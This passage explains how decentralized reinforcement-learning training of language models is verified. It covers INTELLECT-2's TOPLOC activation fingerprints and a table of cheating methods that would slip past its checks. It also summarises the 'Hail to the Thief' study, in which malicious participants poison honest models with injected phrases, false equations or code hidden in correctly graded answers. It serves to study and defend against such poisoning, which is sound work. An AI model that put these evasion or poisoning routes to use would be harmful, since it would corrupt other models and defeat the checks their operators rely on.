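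Strangers could not falsify gradients, but they could save work by generating answers with a smaller model. INTELLECT-2 checked for this with TOPLOC, a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed to let customers check which model a provider is running. As the model generates an answer, the participant records a fingerprint of the last layer's activations every 32 tokens. Each fingerprint covers only the 128 largest values, because rounding differences between processors affect small values much more.

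For example, suppose the six activations are 0.02, 7.1, −0.4, 0.01, 5.3 and 0.3. The two largest are 7.1 in position 2 and 5.3 in position 5. The straight line through these points is 8.3 − 0.6x, where x is the position, so the participant submits only 8.3 and −0.6. The checker runs the model on the same text, finds its own largest activations and compares them with the line. If a different model had its largest value, 6.8, in position 6, the line would give 4.7 there and the comparison would fail.

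With 128 values, the line becomes a curve with 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The real method calculates with whole numbers that wrap around, so it needs one more two-byte number. A fingerprint therefore takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the full activations would need. The checker allows small differences in the values and a limited number of larger ones.

A model has to write an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, but it can read a finished answer in a single pass. Jaghouar and colleagues report that checking an answer can therefore be up to 100 times faster than writing it, and that recording the fingerprints slows a participant down by only about 1%. In Ong and colleagues' tests with three models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, instructions or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. It also worked when the participant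 and the checker used different types of graphics processor.

### How participants could still cheat in INTELLECT-2

A valid fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A participant could generate an answer with a small model and then run the large one over it once to get the fingerprint, so Jaghouar and colleagues added further checks. The last column of the table lists deviations that these checks, as described, would probably miss.

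| Deviation | Check | What could still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing with a smaller model | The large model should not find many of the chosen tokens very unlikely | Text that the large model also finds likely |
| Stopping early to save work | The text has to reach the maximum length, or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10% | Stopping at the first point where the probability exceeds 10% |
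| Choosing easy problems | The participant's address, the training step and its number of earlier submissions determine the problems | Writing several answers to a problem and submitting a favourite |
| Reporting impossible grades | Grades have to lie within set limits | A wrong grade within the limits, unless someone grades the answer again |

Trusted validators carry out these checks. They can save computing power by checking only a random sample, because participants receive rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. The finished model improved on QwQ-32B, which had been the best reasoning model of its size.

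### Correct answers with unwanted content

In some projects without trusted trainers, participants exchange their answers as text, and each trains its own model on everyone's answers. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen) studied whether malicious participants can corrupt honest models in this setting. The attackers' answers reached the correct result but also contained an irrelevant phrase, a false equation or unwanted code. Robust aggregation does not help here because participants exchange no numerical updates to compare or clip.

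The attacks worked quickly on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Gensyn, the company behind Verde, reports in its summary of *Hail to the Thief* that when a quarter of the participants were malicious, the honest models almost always repeated the injected phrase after 20 rounds. Other attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time within 50 rounds. The study's preprint (2025) reports that keeping the correct answers secret from the participants did not prevent the attacks.

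The grading causes the problem. A program checks the final result and gives the whole answer one grade, and training then reinforces everything in a well-graded answer, including the parts that have nothing to do with the result. Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences:

| Defence | Injected phrase detected | False equation detected | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each participant checks whether its own model could have written the text | All | About 20% | Everyone uses the same model |
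| Another language model judges the whole answer | Over 90% | 95% | A capable and trustworthy judge |

Checking the text against one's own model exposes the injected phrase because the model would almost never write it in the middle of a calculation. The same check can miss the false equation, 2 + 2 = 5, because most models give the digit 5 a reasonable probability at that point. INTELLECT-2's check for unlikely tokens works on a similar principle and probably has the same weakness. TOPLOC would not help either, since an attacker can run the right model over an altered answer and obtain a valid fingerprint.

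The judge checks for wrong calculations and irrelevant content, and any answer it classifies as malicious gets a grade of zero. This works even if participants use different models, but it requires running another language model on every answer. Gensyn's summary gives no false rejection rate, so it is unclear how many honest answers were graded zero. The judge also failed on programming tasks because it could not assess the code reliably. Gensyn suggests grading each part of an answer separately, so that training would discourage an injected phrase without discarding the correct reasoning around it. This would require a program that can judge individual steps, which is much harder to build than one that checks a final result.
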